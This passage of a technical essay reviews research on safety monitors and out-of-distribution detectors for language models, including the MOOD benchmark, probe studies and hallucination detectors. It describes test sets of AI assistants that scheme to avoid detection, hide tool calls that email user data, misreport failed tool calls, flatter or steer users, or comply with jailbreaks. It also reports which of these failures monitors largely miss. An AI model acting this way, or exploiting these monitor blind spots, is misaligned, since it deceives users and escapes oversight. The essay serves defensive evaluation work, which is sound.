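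### Failures that are new by construction

Published guard models are trained on very large safety datasets. To test one on an unfamiliar failure, a researcher would have to discover a new kind of failure, and developers would probably add it to the next model's training data. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by training their own monitors on a dataset that leaves out certain failures, so they know which failures are new to the monitors.

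The restricted set has 85,164 conversations, with prompts from the hh-rlhf dataset. A language model wrote replies with varying levels of harmful intent, and a second model rated the harm. Feng and colleagues used these ratings to label each conversation safe or unsafe. The monitors start from pretrained language models that have surely processed plenty of code and flattery, so the failures are new only relative to the later training. Feng and colleagues argue that guard models learn what counts as unsafe during this later training.

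Seven test sets contain the failures they left out:

| Test set | What the assistant does | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request written to get past its safety training | 583 |
| Missing tools | Reports success after a function call failed, or pretends that a function exists | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool calls | Makes an extra function call, such as emailing the user's data, and doesn't mention it | 1,488 |
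| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 1,998 |
| Scheming | Writes out a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection, then answers | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user at the expense of the truth | 2,203 |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user towards harmful behaviour | 1,499 |

The prompts in the first four sets differ from those in training. The last three use the same kind of prompts as the training data, so only the replies are new.

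To check for leakage, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the training data for each failure. It found matches in at most 4% of conversations, except that 7.8% of the guard model's training sample matched the description of "controlling". They attribute most matches to errors by the language model, but the guard model also did best on the "controlling" set, which may therefore be less novel than the others.

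The test conversations overlap with the training data in length and reading difficulty, so neither feature trivially separates them, but format might. The scheming replies open with visible notes, and the function-calling sets contain structured calls. MOOD has no test sets of honest function calls or secure code, which would show whether a monitor responds to the failure or to the format.

### Adding OOD scores to a guard model

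The main results use Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned as a guard model. Feng and colleagues combine its score with an OOD score:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

The two OOD scores are perplexity under a model tuned on safe conversations and the Mahalanobis distance from safe conversations, computed from the guard model's vector for the last token. The threshold is set so that the monitor flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. Recall is the share of unsafe conversations it flags.

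The weight $\lambda$ on distance trades off detecting unfamiliar failures against detecting familiar ones. Suppose ordinary safe conversations have a guard score of −4 and distances between 50 and 70. A familiar failure has a guard score of 3 and a distance of 55, and an unfamiliar one has −4 and 95. With $\lambda=0.1$, safe conversations score at most 3, while the two failures score 8.5 and 5.5, so a threshold of 3 catches both. With $\lambda=1$, safe conversations score up to 66 and the familiar failure only 58, so the monitor misses it. Feng and colleagues choose the largest $\lambda$ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar failures, which requires no examples of unfamiliar ones.

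| Recall at 1% false positives | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
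| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Mean of these seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that adding OOD scores raises average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. These averages include the familiar failures, on which recall is about 91% with or without the scores. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, average recall is lower, but the gain is slightly larger.

The OOD scores help, but so does accepting more false alarms. At 2% false positives, the guard model alone reaches 44.1% on Feng and colleagues' average. At a stricter 0.5%, adding both OOD scores raises the average by only 1.8 points. (Their comparison of thresholds also gives 44.8% for the full combination at 1%, not 45.7%, so differences of about a point mean little.)

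Feng and colleagues also conclude that adding OOD detection to a guard model helps more than making the model 20 times larger. This holds for the Qwen2.5 models, where the smallest with both OOD scores averages 36.7% and the largest without them 36.0%, but not for the Gemma models, where the corresponding figures are 34.8% and 40.4%. The largest Gemma model also gained only 0.4 points from both scores, which they suggest may be because its training settings were unsuitable.

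Two other approaches did worse. Taking the highest score from an ensemble of five guard models gave slightly lower recall than using a single one, because the five gave very similar scores. Asking an instruction-tuned model to rate how well each conversation followed a set of principles gave an average recall of 18.2% with Gemma 2 9B and zero with the other five models. The models rated some safe conversations so low that a threshold with 1% false positives caught few or no unsafe ones.

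### Why code and function calls go undetected

The OOD scores barely helped with code and function calls, even though these look different from ordinary chat. Feng and colleagues suggest that perplexity helped little because it averages over all the tokens. A sycophantic reply contains many surprising words of praise, but a false report about a function call may contain only a few unusual tokens. The structured text around those tokens is probably easy to predict, which would lower the average further, as copied words did in the Antonym challenge set.

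For Mahalanobis distance, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of the largest Qwen guard model in two dimensions. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, and code and function calls lay far from that line. They say the distance score helps most on such sets, but they measure this by relative change. Recall on insecure code rose from zero to 3.2%, an infinite relative increase, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%. The guard model may be so confident that code is safe that a small $\lambda$ can't outweigh that confidence.

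### Harmless conversations in Swahili

MOOD includes a test that was missing from the evaluation of T3, the safety filter that models only safe prompts. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and measured how many each monitor flagged:

| Monitor | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
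| With both | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The monitor with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations but only 1.8% of conversations with insecure code. Both are new to the monitor, so its flags depend heavily on the kind of novelty. The guard model flagged none of the Swahili conversations, but this is not clear evidence that it understands Swahili. MOOD has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so a guard model that rated everything in Swahili as safe would get the same result.

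Twenty examples can make a large difference because they change the covariance. Suppose safe conversations have a variance of 1 along some direction, and Swahili ones lie $D=100$ units from the mean along it. Their squared distance is then 10,000. If Swahili makes up a share $p$ of the reference, the squared distance becomes about

$$\frac{\left((1-p)D\right)^2}{1+p(1-p)D^2}$$

With 20 conversations in 40,000, $p$ is 0.0005 and the result is about 1,670. The added examples increase the variance in the one direction where Swahili differs, and distances in other directions stay the same. This would explain why average recall on the failures remained at 44.8%. But harmful conversations in Swahili would also become less distant, so detecting them would depend mainly on the guard model.

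Feng and colleagues take the result as support for adding harmless anomalies to the reference as they turn up. That seems practical for a language, which is easy to identify and sample. But 7.6% is still well above the 1% rate on familiar conversations, and operators would have to discover each new kind of harmless text through the false alarms it causes.

### Training on more kinds of failure

A developer could instead label more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues tested this by training a guard model on the original data plus six of the seven failure sets, then measuring recall on the seventh. Across the seven held-out sets, recall with Gemma 2 9B averaged 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both OOD scores. Recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% on scheming and from 2.8% to 40.7% on hidden tool calls, but reached only 1.9% on insecure code.

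Some of this improvement comes from similarities between the sets. Training on hidden tool calls alone raised recall on missing tools to 28.4%. To account for this, Feng and colleagues also trained six guard models on one extra set each and counted a failure as detected if any of the six flagged it. This "union" averaged 47.0%, and they conclude that diversity helps with only some failures. But the comparison favours the union, because six models that each flag 1% of safe conversations could together flag up to 6%. So diversity may help more than they suggest.

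The added sets contain only failures, so a guard model could also learn that function calls are unsafe in general. Higher recall on the other function-calling set therefore wouldn't show whether the model had learned to recognise deception or just function calls.

### What probes learn from labelled prompts

Research on probes gives more direct evidence of what labelled monitors learn. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal state while the model itself stays unchanged. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last-layer vector of each prompt's final token, using one malicious and one harmless dataset at a time. (Wang and colleagues published the final version in the Findings of ACL in July 2026.)

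The probes classified new prompts from their training datasets with over 98% accuracy. The probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B with the malicious dataset ForbiddenQuestions reached 99.4%. It caught only 15.2% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 7.5% of those in HarmBench, although it accepted 94.2% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. It classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, whether or not they were. These accuracies were measured at a fixed threshold, so the probe might still have scored the harmful prompts as more harmful than the harmless ones.

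Naive Bayes classifiers using only counts of words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% on the original datasets. As with the bag-of-words oracle, this doesn't show whether the probes themselves rely on wording.

A controlled experiment tested this by separating wording from intent. GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones and kept the grammar, so a question about making a bomb became "How to make a bread". It then rephrased these cleaned prompts to remove the typical sentence patterns of the malicious datasets. All the resulting prompts should be harmless, so every flag is a false alarm:

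| Model | Source of prompts | Cleaned prompts flagged | Cleaned and rephrased prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

(Wang and colleagues report accuracy, the share correctly classified as harmless, so these figures are 100% minus theirs.)

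The cleaned prompts are good evidence that sentence patterns alone can trigger a flag. GPT-4o was told to choose similar-sounding words, which made some of the prompts odd and may have added to the false alarms. The recovery after rephrasing is harder to interpret, because these probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless anyway and could be right about the rephrased ones by default. Rephrasing the harmful originals in the same way would have been a fair comparison.

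The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Wang and colleagues conclude that probes mainly learn such trigger words and "instructional patterns", meaning typical phrasing and formatting.

When asked directly whether the original prompts were harmful, the language models classified at least 96.5% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues infer that the models understand harmfulness but the probes do not use this knowledge. Testing this inference would also require asking the models about the cleaned prompts, because the original ones still contain their trigger words.

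### Holding out a whole dataset

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on a single malicious dataset, which makes learning its wording especially likely. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that an AI system processes). Ordinary cross-validation trains and tests on different prompts from the same datasets. Fomin compared it with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, where the probe trains on all datasets but one and the test uses the one left out:

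| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The drop is large, but much smaller than in Wang and colleagues' tests. With Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench when AdvBench was left out of training, while the best of Wang and colleagues' probes for that model caught 41.7%. The studies used different classifiers, but more varied training data probably explains much of the difference. Fomin's probe still caught only 42.8% of HarmBench.

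Many of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so any feature that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. A classifier trained to identify the source of a prompt was right 96.6% of the time. But single-label datasets can't explain the whole drop, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

Fomin looked for shortcuts among sparse-autoencoder features of the model's internal state. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ when the classifier trains on all datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. Its retention is

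$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a feature's weight of 2.0 changes to 1.8 without one dataset and to 0.06 without another, its retention is 0.03, and its importance depends almost entirely on the second dataset. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut when its retention is at most 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts for Llama and 22 for Gemma. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the share of shortcuts for Llama from 14% to 56%.

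Removing the 14 Llama features lowered AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carry similar information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the drop. Removing the 16 directions that best identified datasets made detection slightly worse overall. Recall rose by 21.4 points on one set of injected emails and fell by 34.4 points on another set of injections. Information about source and harm seems to overlap, so removing one can also remove part of the other.

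### Asking the model to classify first

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to make probes transfer better by changing what the language model processes. They added a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the input, and trained the probe on the internal state at the end of that instruction. They tested nine malicious datasets, each left out of training in turn, against one shared pool of harmless prompts. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B:

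| Instruction added | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.898 | 30.9% |
| Read the message carefully | 0.893 | 21.8% |
| Classify as A or B | 0.934 | 22.5% |
| Classify as malicious or benign | 0.936 | 50.5% |

The meaningless labels A and B improved the ranking almost as much as the real ones, but only the real ones improved recall at the strict threshold. Gemma's ranking improved by a similar amount, while Qwen, whose AUROC was already high, improved little. Recall at 1% is noisy, and David and Fomin treat the size of its increase as uncertain.

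David and Fomin present the A/B result as a reply to Wang and colleagues on trigger words, since the gain occurs without attack vocabulary such as "malicious" in the instruction. But Wang and colleagues were concerned with words in the user's prompt, and a probe with the A/B instruction might still flag a question about killing a Python process. The 13 benchmarks include neither XSTest nor the cleaned prompts. David and Fomin don't reply to Wang and colleagues on instructional patterns, and they don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

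### Where labels and distances differ

A classifier learns from labels which differences between texts matter, whereas a distance score counts every difference that its embedding and covariance preserve. This is also why a classifier trained on labels could detect hate speech using the same features that produced a reversed ranking with Saghir's distance score. In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests, a training-free Mahalanobis method was 5.8 percentage points less accurate than the probe trained on labels, and the largest gaps were on indirect injections.

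How much labels help depends on what they cover. Fomin also tested Llama Guard, a published guard model trained to recognise harmful conversations. It caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect injections, and wrongly flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts.

The distance score in MOOD also benefits from labels, even though it is fitted only to safe conversations. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised Feng and colleagues' average recall from 38.8% to 39.4% with last-token activations from the original pretrained model, and to 44.8% with activations from the guard model. Uppaal and colleagues found the opposite for separating datasets, where classifier training made distances less useful. Training on safety labels probably makes the harm-related differences that MOOD tests more prominent. Feng and colleagues warn that this training can also erase distinctions that didn't matter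 in the training data, so a distance computed from the guard model's activations may miss some of the same failures as the guard model.

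## Testing what a flag means before claiming reliability

Feng and colleagues discovered that their distance score flagged almost every harmless Swahili conversation because they tested for it. Tests of this kind are cheap compared with building a detector, and a developer can run them before claiming that the detector is reliable. Each step supports a different conclusion:

| Step | What it can show | What it leaves open |
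|---|---|---|
| State the claim and the ID reference | Which results would count against the detector | Whether the claim is true |
| Fix the direction of the score | How well the score works without hindsight | Why a ranking is reversed |
| Run cheap baselines, such as length, language and word counts | Whether a shortcut is enough to pass the test | Whether the detector takes that shortcut |
| Match texts on a suspected feature | How much performance remains when the feature can't help | The effect of other differences between the groups |
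| Edit the feature within a text | Whether the feature changes the score | How much it matters in actual use |
| Add benign controls | Whether harmless texts with the same surface features get flagged | Harmless texts that nobody thought to include |
| Report false positives by group | Whose texts get the false flags | Why they get them |

### Stating the claim

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that OOD detection is too broad to be meaningful unless the task is specified. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should simply identify the bed. They conclude that a detector should flag only semantic shifts and that the model should be robust to other shifts. That goal is sensible, but many models don't meet it. The image classifier that Guérin and colleagues tested classified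 only 37.9% of the brightest photographs correctly, so a warning about brightness would have been useful.

The newspaper with the summariser could use the past year's articles as the detector's reference and claim that editors reject summaries of flagged texts more often than summaries of unflagged ones. This claim would be false if editors rejected both equally often. It is better than claiming that the detector "finds unusual texts", which almost any difference from the newspaper's articles would satisfy.

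### What a cheap baseline can show

A word counter, a language identifier and a bag-of-words classifier are quick to run on the same test as the detector. If one of them does nearly as well, the test can't show that the detector does anything more sophisticated.

Ahmed and Courville showed this for images. Researchers commonly trained on CIFAR-10 and used other image collections as OOD data. As a baseline, Ahmed and Courville fitted a mixture of three bell curves to the colour values of individual pixels, which contain no information about shapes. Its average precision, which summarises over all thresholds the share of flagged images that are OOD, was between 96.8% and 99.8% on four of the five OOD sets. This compared well with recently published detectors.

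On the fifth set, crops from photographs of scenes, the baseline scored only 58.1%. Many of the crops were patches of nearly uniform colour, and a score that measured only edge strength reached about 87.5%. A weak result from one baseline therefore doesn't mean a test is free of shortcuts.

They also ran a harder test, which a few earlier studies had used. They left one CIFAR-10 class out of training and used it as the OOD set, repeating this for all ten classes. The pixel baseline averaged 11.2%, barely above the 10% expected by chance when one image in ten is OOD. MSP averaged 34.9%, but ranged from 14.1% for automobiles to 49.1% for deer. This variation is a good reason to leave out each class in turn, as they recommend. A single chosen class might have a distinctive background, such as race cars, which usually appear on race tracks.

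### Hallucination benchmarks that contain the answer

Cheap baselines have also changed the interpretation of tests for hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that language models produce. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 detection methods on six collections of questions and answers. In four of the collections, the prompt already contained both a correct and a false answer. Their baseline, TxtEmb, measures the overlap between answers by their words, with more weight on rare words. These are AUROCs for the baseline and three detectors that use the internal states of Llama-3.3-70B:

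| Method | HaluEval (answers in prompt) | TruthfulQA (answers in prompt) | HaluBench (no answers in prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TxtEmb | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| DRIFT, a probe on changes between layers | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA, a probe on one layer | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance across ten sampled answers | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 |

The baseline's AUROC of 0.98 shows that wording alone is enough to pass the HaluEval test. An internal-state method with a similar score may not be detecting wording, though, because two methods can reach the same AUROC using different signals. Hussain and Kantarcioglu therefore go too far in concluding that any such method is detecting wording rather than hallucination. The wording was also available to SAPLMA on HaluEval, yet it scored close to chance.

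Better evidence comes from an intervention. DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when DRIFT was retested with answers that the model generated freely. (The paper's verification results give the first figure as 0.91, which would make the fall somewhat smaller.) The fall shows that most of DRIFT's performance on HaluEval depended on how the benchmark was built. It doesn't isolate one cause, because the new test both changed the answers and removed them from the prompt.

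The printed formula for the TxtEmb baseline compares the false answer with the correct one, which would give both answers to a question the same score. Presumably the program compares the answer being tested with the correct one. If so, TxtEmb uses information that a deployed detector lacks, much like the bag-of-words oracle of Arora and colleagues. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also state that TxtEmb performs at chance when the prompt contains no answers, but it scores 0.77 on HaluBench in their results. DRIFT scores well above that, at 0.91, though some of its performance may still come from wording.

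Other routine checks can't replace a baseline. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled the labels thirty times and recalculated the AUROC, which averaged 0.50 even for a method whose perfect score on HaluEval they attribute to wording. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every feature of the text, including the shortcut. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports similar checks on another hallucination detector, whose performance also fell to chance with permuted labels. Such checks can catch programming errors and labels that leak into the features, but a detector that relies on a shortcut still passes them because the shortcut is a real pattern in the data.

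### Matching and editing

To learn whether a detector relies on a shortcut feature, a developer has to remove or change that feature. Saghir removed length as a cue by matching texts on length, and a score that had separated spam very well then performed nearly at chance. Such a drop means the detector probably used the matched feature or something correlated with it. A detector that still performs well after matching doesn't need the feature, at least on the texts that remain.

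Editing can separate features that always occur together. Recipes differ from news articles in both subject and format, so the newspaper can't tell from ordinary recipes which of the two its detector responds to. It could rewrite recipes as continuous prose, and rewrite news stories with a list of quantities followed by numbered steps. Suppose the detector then flags these shares of each kind:

| Subject | Written as an article | Written as a recipe |
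|---|---|---|
| News | 5% | 70% |
| Cooking | 12% | 78% |

Changing the format raises the flag rate by about 65 percentage points, compared with 7 or 8 for changing the subject, so the detector responds mostly to format. It would miss most cooking texts in ordinary prose, which is a serious fault if the newspaper wants to catch unfamiliar subjects.

The detector may flag a news story edited to include numbered steps simply because such a text is odd. The newspaper should therefore also rewrite some articles without changing their format. If the detector flags those more often too, rewriting itself affects the score. Smirnov's experiment with grammar corrections included a similar comparison, in which edits to clean news articles had almost no effect.

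### Benign controls

The news stories in recipe format are benign controls because they share a surface feature with the OOD texts but are about a subject the newspaper covers. Without such controls, even a perfect AUROC can come from a score that depends only on language.

A small set of harmless control texts can rule out only a very high rate of false flags. If a detector wrongly flags a share $p$ of some kind of harmless text, the chance that it flags none of $n$ independent examples is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5% for $n=50$ and $p=5.8\%$, so 50 controls without a flag are compatible with a false positive rate of almost 6%. Ruling out a rate of 1% at the same 5% level takes about 300 controls without a flag.

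### Fixing the direction of the score

The activation variance score assumes that a model's internal states vary more between sampled answers when the model is wrong. On TruthfulQA, which contains many popular misconceptions, its AUROC was 0.27. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain that models repeat such myths confidently, and they also report a "flipped" AUROC of 0.73, which treats low variance as the sign of error. But on HaluBench the score reached 0.82 in its original direction. An operator who doesn't know which kind of question is coming has to choose one direction for both.

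Choosing the direction afterwards also makes useless scores look better. With 50 texts in each group, the AUROC of an uninformative score varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.058. If the researcher always reports the better direction, the average reported AUROC rises to about 0.55.

### Results that don't carry over

A developer might hope to skip some of this work by choosing a detector that did well elsewhere. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NLP-ADBench*, compared 19 methods on eight datasets and found no single best one. LUNAR, which learns from distances between neighbouring texts, had the highest AUROC on five datasets when it used OpenAI's embeddings. DATE, which trains a language model to recognise replaced words, won on both spam collections. The difference could be large:

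| Dataset | What counts as an anomaly | DATE | LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS messages | Spam | 0.940 | 0.719 |
| Email | Spam | 0.970 | 0.934 |
| Yelp reviews | Negative reviews | 0.609 | 0.945 |
| Short texts labelled by emotion | Fear | 0.629 | 0.933 |

They suggest that DATE does better on short texts with distinctive words, such as the phone numbers and urgent phrases in SMS spam. Their measurements don't support this very well. The emotion texts are as short as the SMS messages and have more distinctive vocabulary by the paper's measure, but LUNAR easily won there. DATE won on the emails, which are long and have less distinctive vocabulary.

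In the last two rows, a negative review is an anomaly only because the benchmark treats positive reviews as normal and keeps negative ones rare. LUNAR's 0.945 is good evidence that it can separate negative reviews from positive ones, but an operator who wants to find fake reviews would need another test.

### Rare targets and false flags

Suppose an operator receives 10,000 texts, of which 100 are targets, meaning texts that the detector should flag. The detector catches 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It produces 95 correct flags and $0.05\times 9{,}900=495$ false ones, so the share of flags that are right, called precision, is

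$$\frac{95}{95+495}\approx 16\%$$

In general, with a share $\pi$ of targets, a recall of $r$ and a false positive rate of $f$,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

On a test set with equal numbers of targets and ordinary texts, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. For half of its flags to be right on the 10,000 texts, its false positive rate would have to be below 1%.

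A precision of 16% can still be useful if people check the flags, because they can find 95 targets by reading 590 texts instead of all 10,000. *HalluScan* (2026) includes a baseline that flags everything, and its precision equals the share of targets, which is 1% in this example. But a system that automatically blocks flagged texts would block about five legitimate texts for each target.

AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the targets are, so it can't reveal this problem. It also doesn't determine how many false flags a detector raises at a useful threshold. For example, two detectors could score the same 10,000 texts, 100 of them targets, and both have an AUROC of 0.95. If the first ranks 95 targets above all the ordinary texts and the other five below them, it can catch 95 targets without a single false flag. If the second ranks 495 ordinary texts above all the targets, and the targets above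 the rest, it can't catch any targets without first flagging those 495 texts.

*The Model's Tell* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions or documents, and reports recall at a fixed false positive rate alongside AUROC. At 5% false positives, recall was at least 87.1% for every model and test condition. An operator can use these rates to estimate how many flags would be right. If one input in a hundred were an attack, roughly 15% of the flags would be.

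Ahmed and Courville prefer average precision to AUROC because anomalies are usually rare. But average precision is only realistic if anomalies are as rare in the test set as in actual use. *NLP-ADBench* trains on 70% of the normal texts and tests on the remaining 30% together with all the anomalies, which makes anomalies about three times as common. In the SMS collection, their share rises from 3.3% to 10.2%. A detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have 68% precision on the test set but 39% on the whole collection.

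An overall rate can also hide which texts get the false flags, as with the detector that wrongly flagged 16% of formal human texts but only 1.7% of human texts overall. Separate rates for each group reveal the problem, but only if somebody has recorded each text's group. They don't explain it, because the groups may differ in subject and layout as well as formality.

### Whether measured shift predicts failure

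A model doesn't always do worse as its inputs change, though operators often monitor for shift because they expect it to. The classifier trained on film reviews, for example, did slightly better on Yelp reviews. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested the connection between shift and performance on a larger scale, using English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models.

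They divided the prompts by time, by user group (how early people started using the service and how heavily they used it), and by location. For each of 192 combinations of training and test data, they fine-tuned a model on one part of the collection and tested it on 100 prompts from another. They compared it with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data from the same part as the test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which model answered each prompt better. They did this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, for a total of 57,600 comparisons.

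To measure shift, they mainly used MAUVE, which compares two sets of texts by their embeddings. It is close to 1 for similar sets and falls towards 0 as they diverge:

| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Model loses to oracle | Model beats oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
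| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Most of the remaining comparisons were ties. Seegmiller and Preum summarise the results as a 73% average loss, which is the average of the three loss rates. It doesn't mean that answers became 73% worse, since an answer can lose to the oracle's and still be good. The effect is small for time, because two equally good models with the same number of ties would each lose about 41% of comparisons.

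They find that shift and loss rate both rise as the gap between training and test months grows, and describe the two as correlated, but give no coefficient. Across the three kinds of difference, MAUVE predicts loss rate poorly. User groups differed least by MAUVE, but the models lost almost as often as they did across locations. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for time, but the loss rate was 77%, compared with 44% for time.

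Perplexity did no better. By that measure, the user groups were slightly more alike than random samples of prompts, so a monitor based on perplexity would have given no warning. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models' extensive pretraining makes most prompts unsurprising. (The printed values are around 0.01, although perplexity as they define it can't be less than 1, so they must be on some other scale.)

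The loss rates of 87% and 88% are surprisingly high for models that differ only in 5,000 to 10,000 training examples. Better training data in some groups can't be the main reason, because every pair of groups appears in both directions and a model with better data should have won often in one of them. Repeated prompts may explain part of the loss rates. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates but note that heavy users often submitted variations of one template. An oracle trained on some variations and tested on others has an advantage that has little to do with shift. Comparing models trained on two random samples would have shown how often a model loses when there is no shift.

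Language may also contribute to the differences between locations. Although only prompts classified as English were kept, one example from Paris is in French. Running a language identifier on each location's prompts would show how common this is.

Even a strong relationship between MAUVE and failure would only help an operator decide when to retest or retrain a model. MAUVE compares whole sets, here 1,000 prompts at a time, so it can't identify which answers to withhold. To test whether a flag can, the newspaper's editors would have to grade the summaries of both flagged and unflagged texts. They should compare the grades separately for each source, because a score can track differences in quality between sources, as Ren and colleagues' distance score did, and still miss the bad summaries within a single source.
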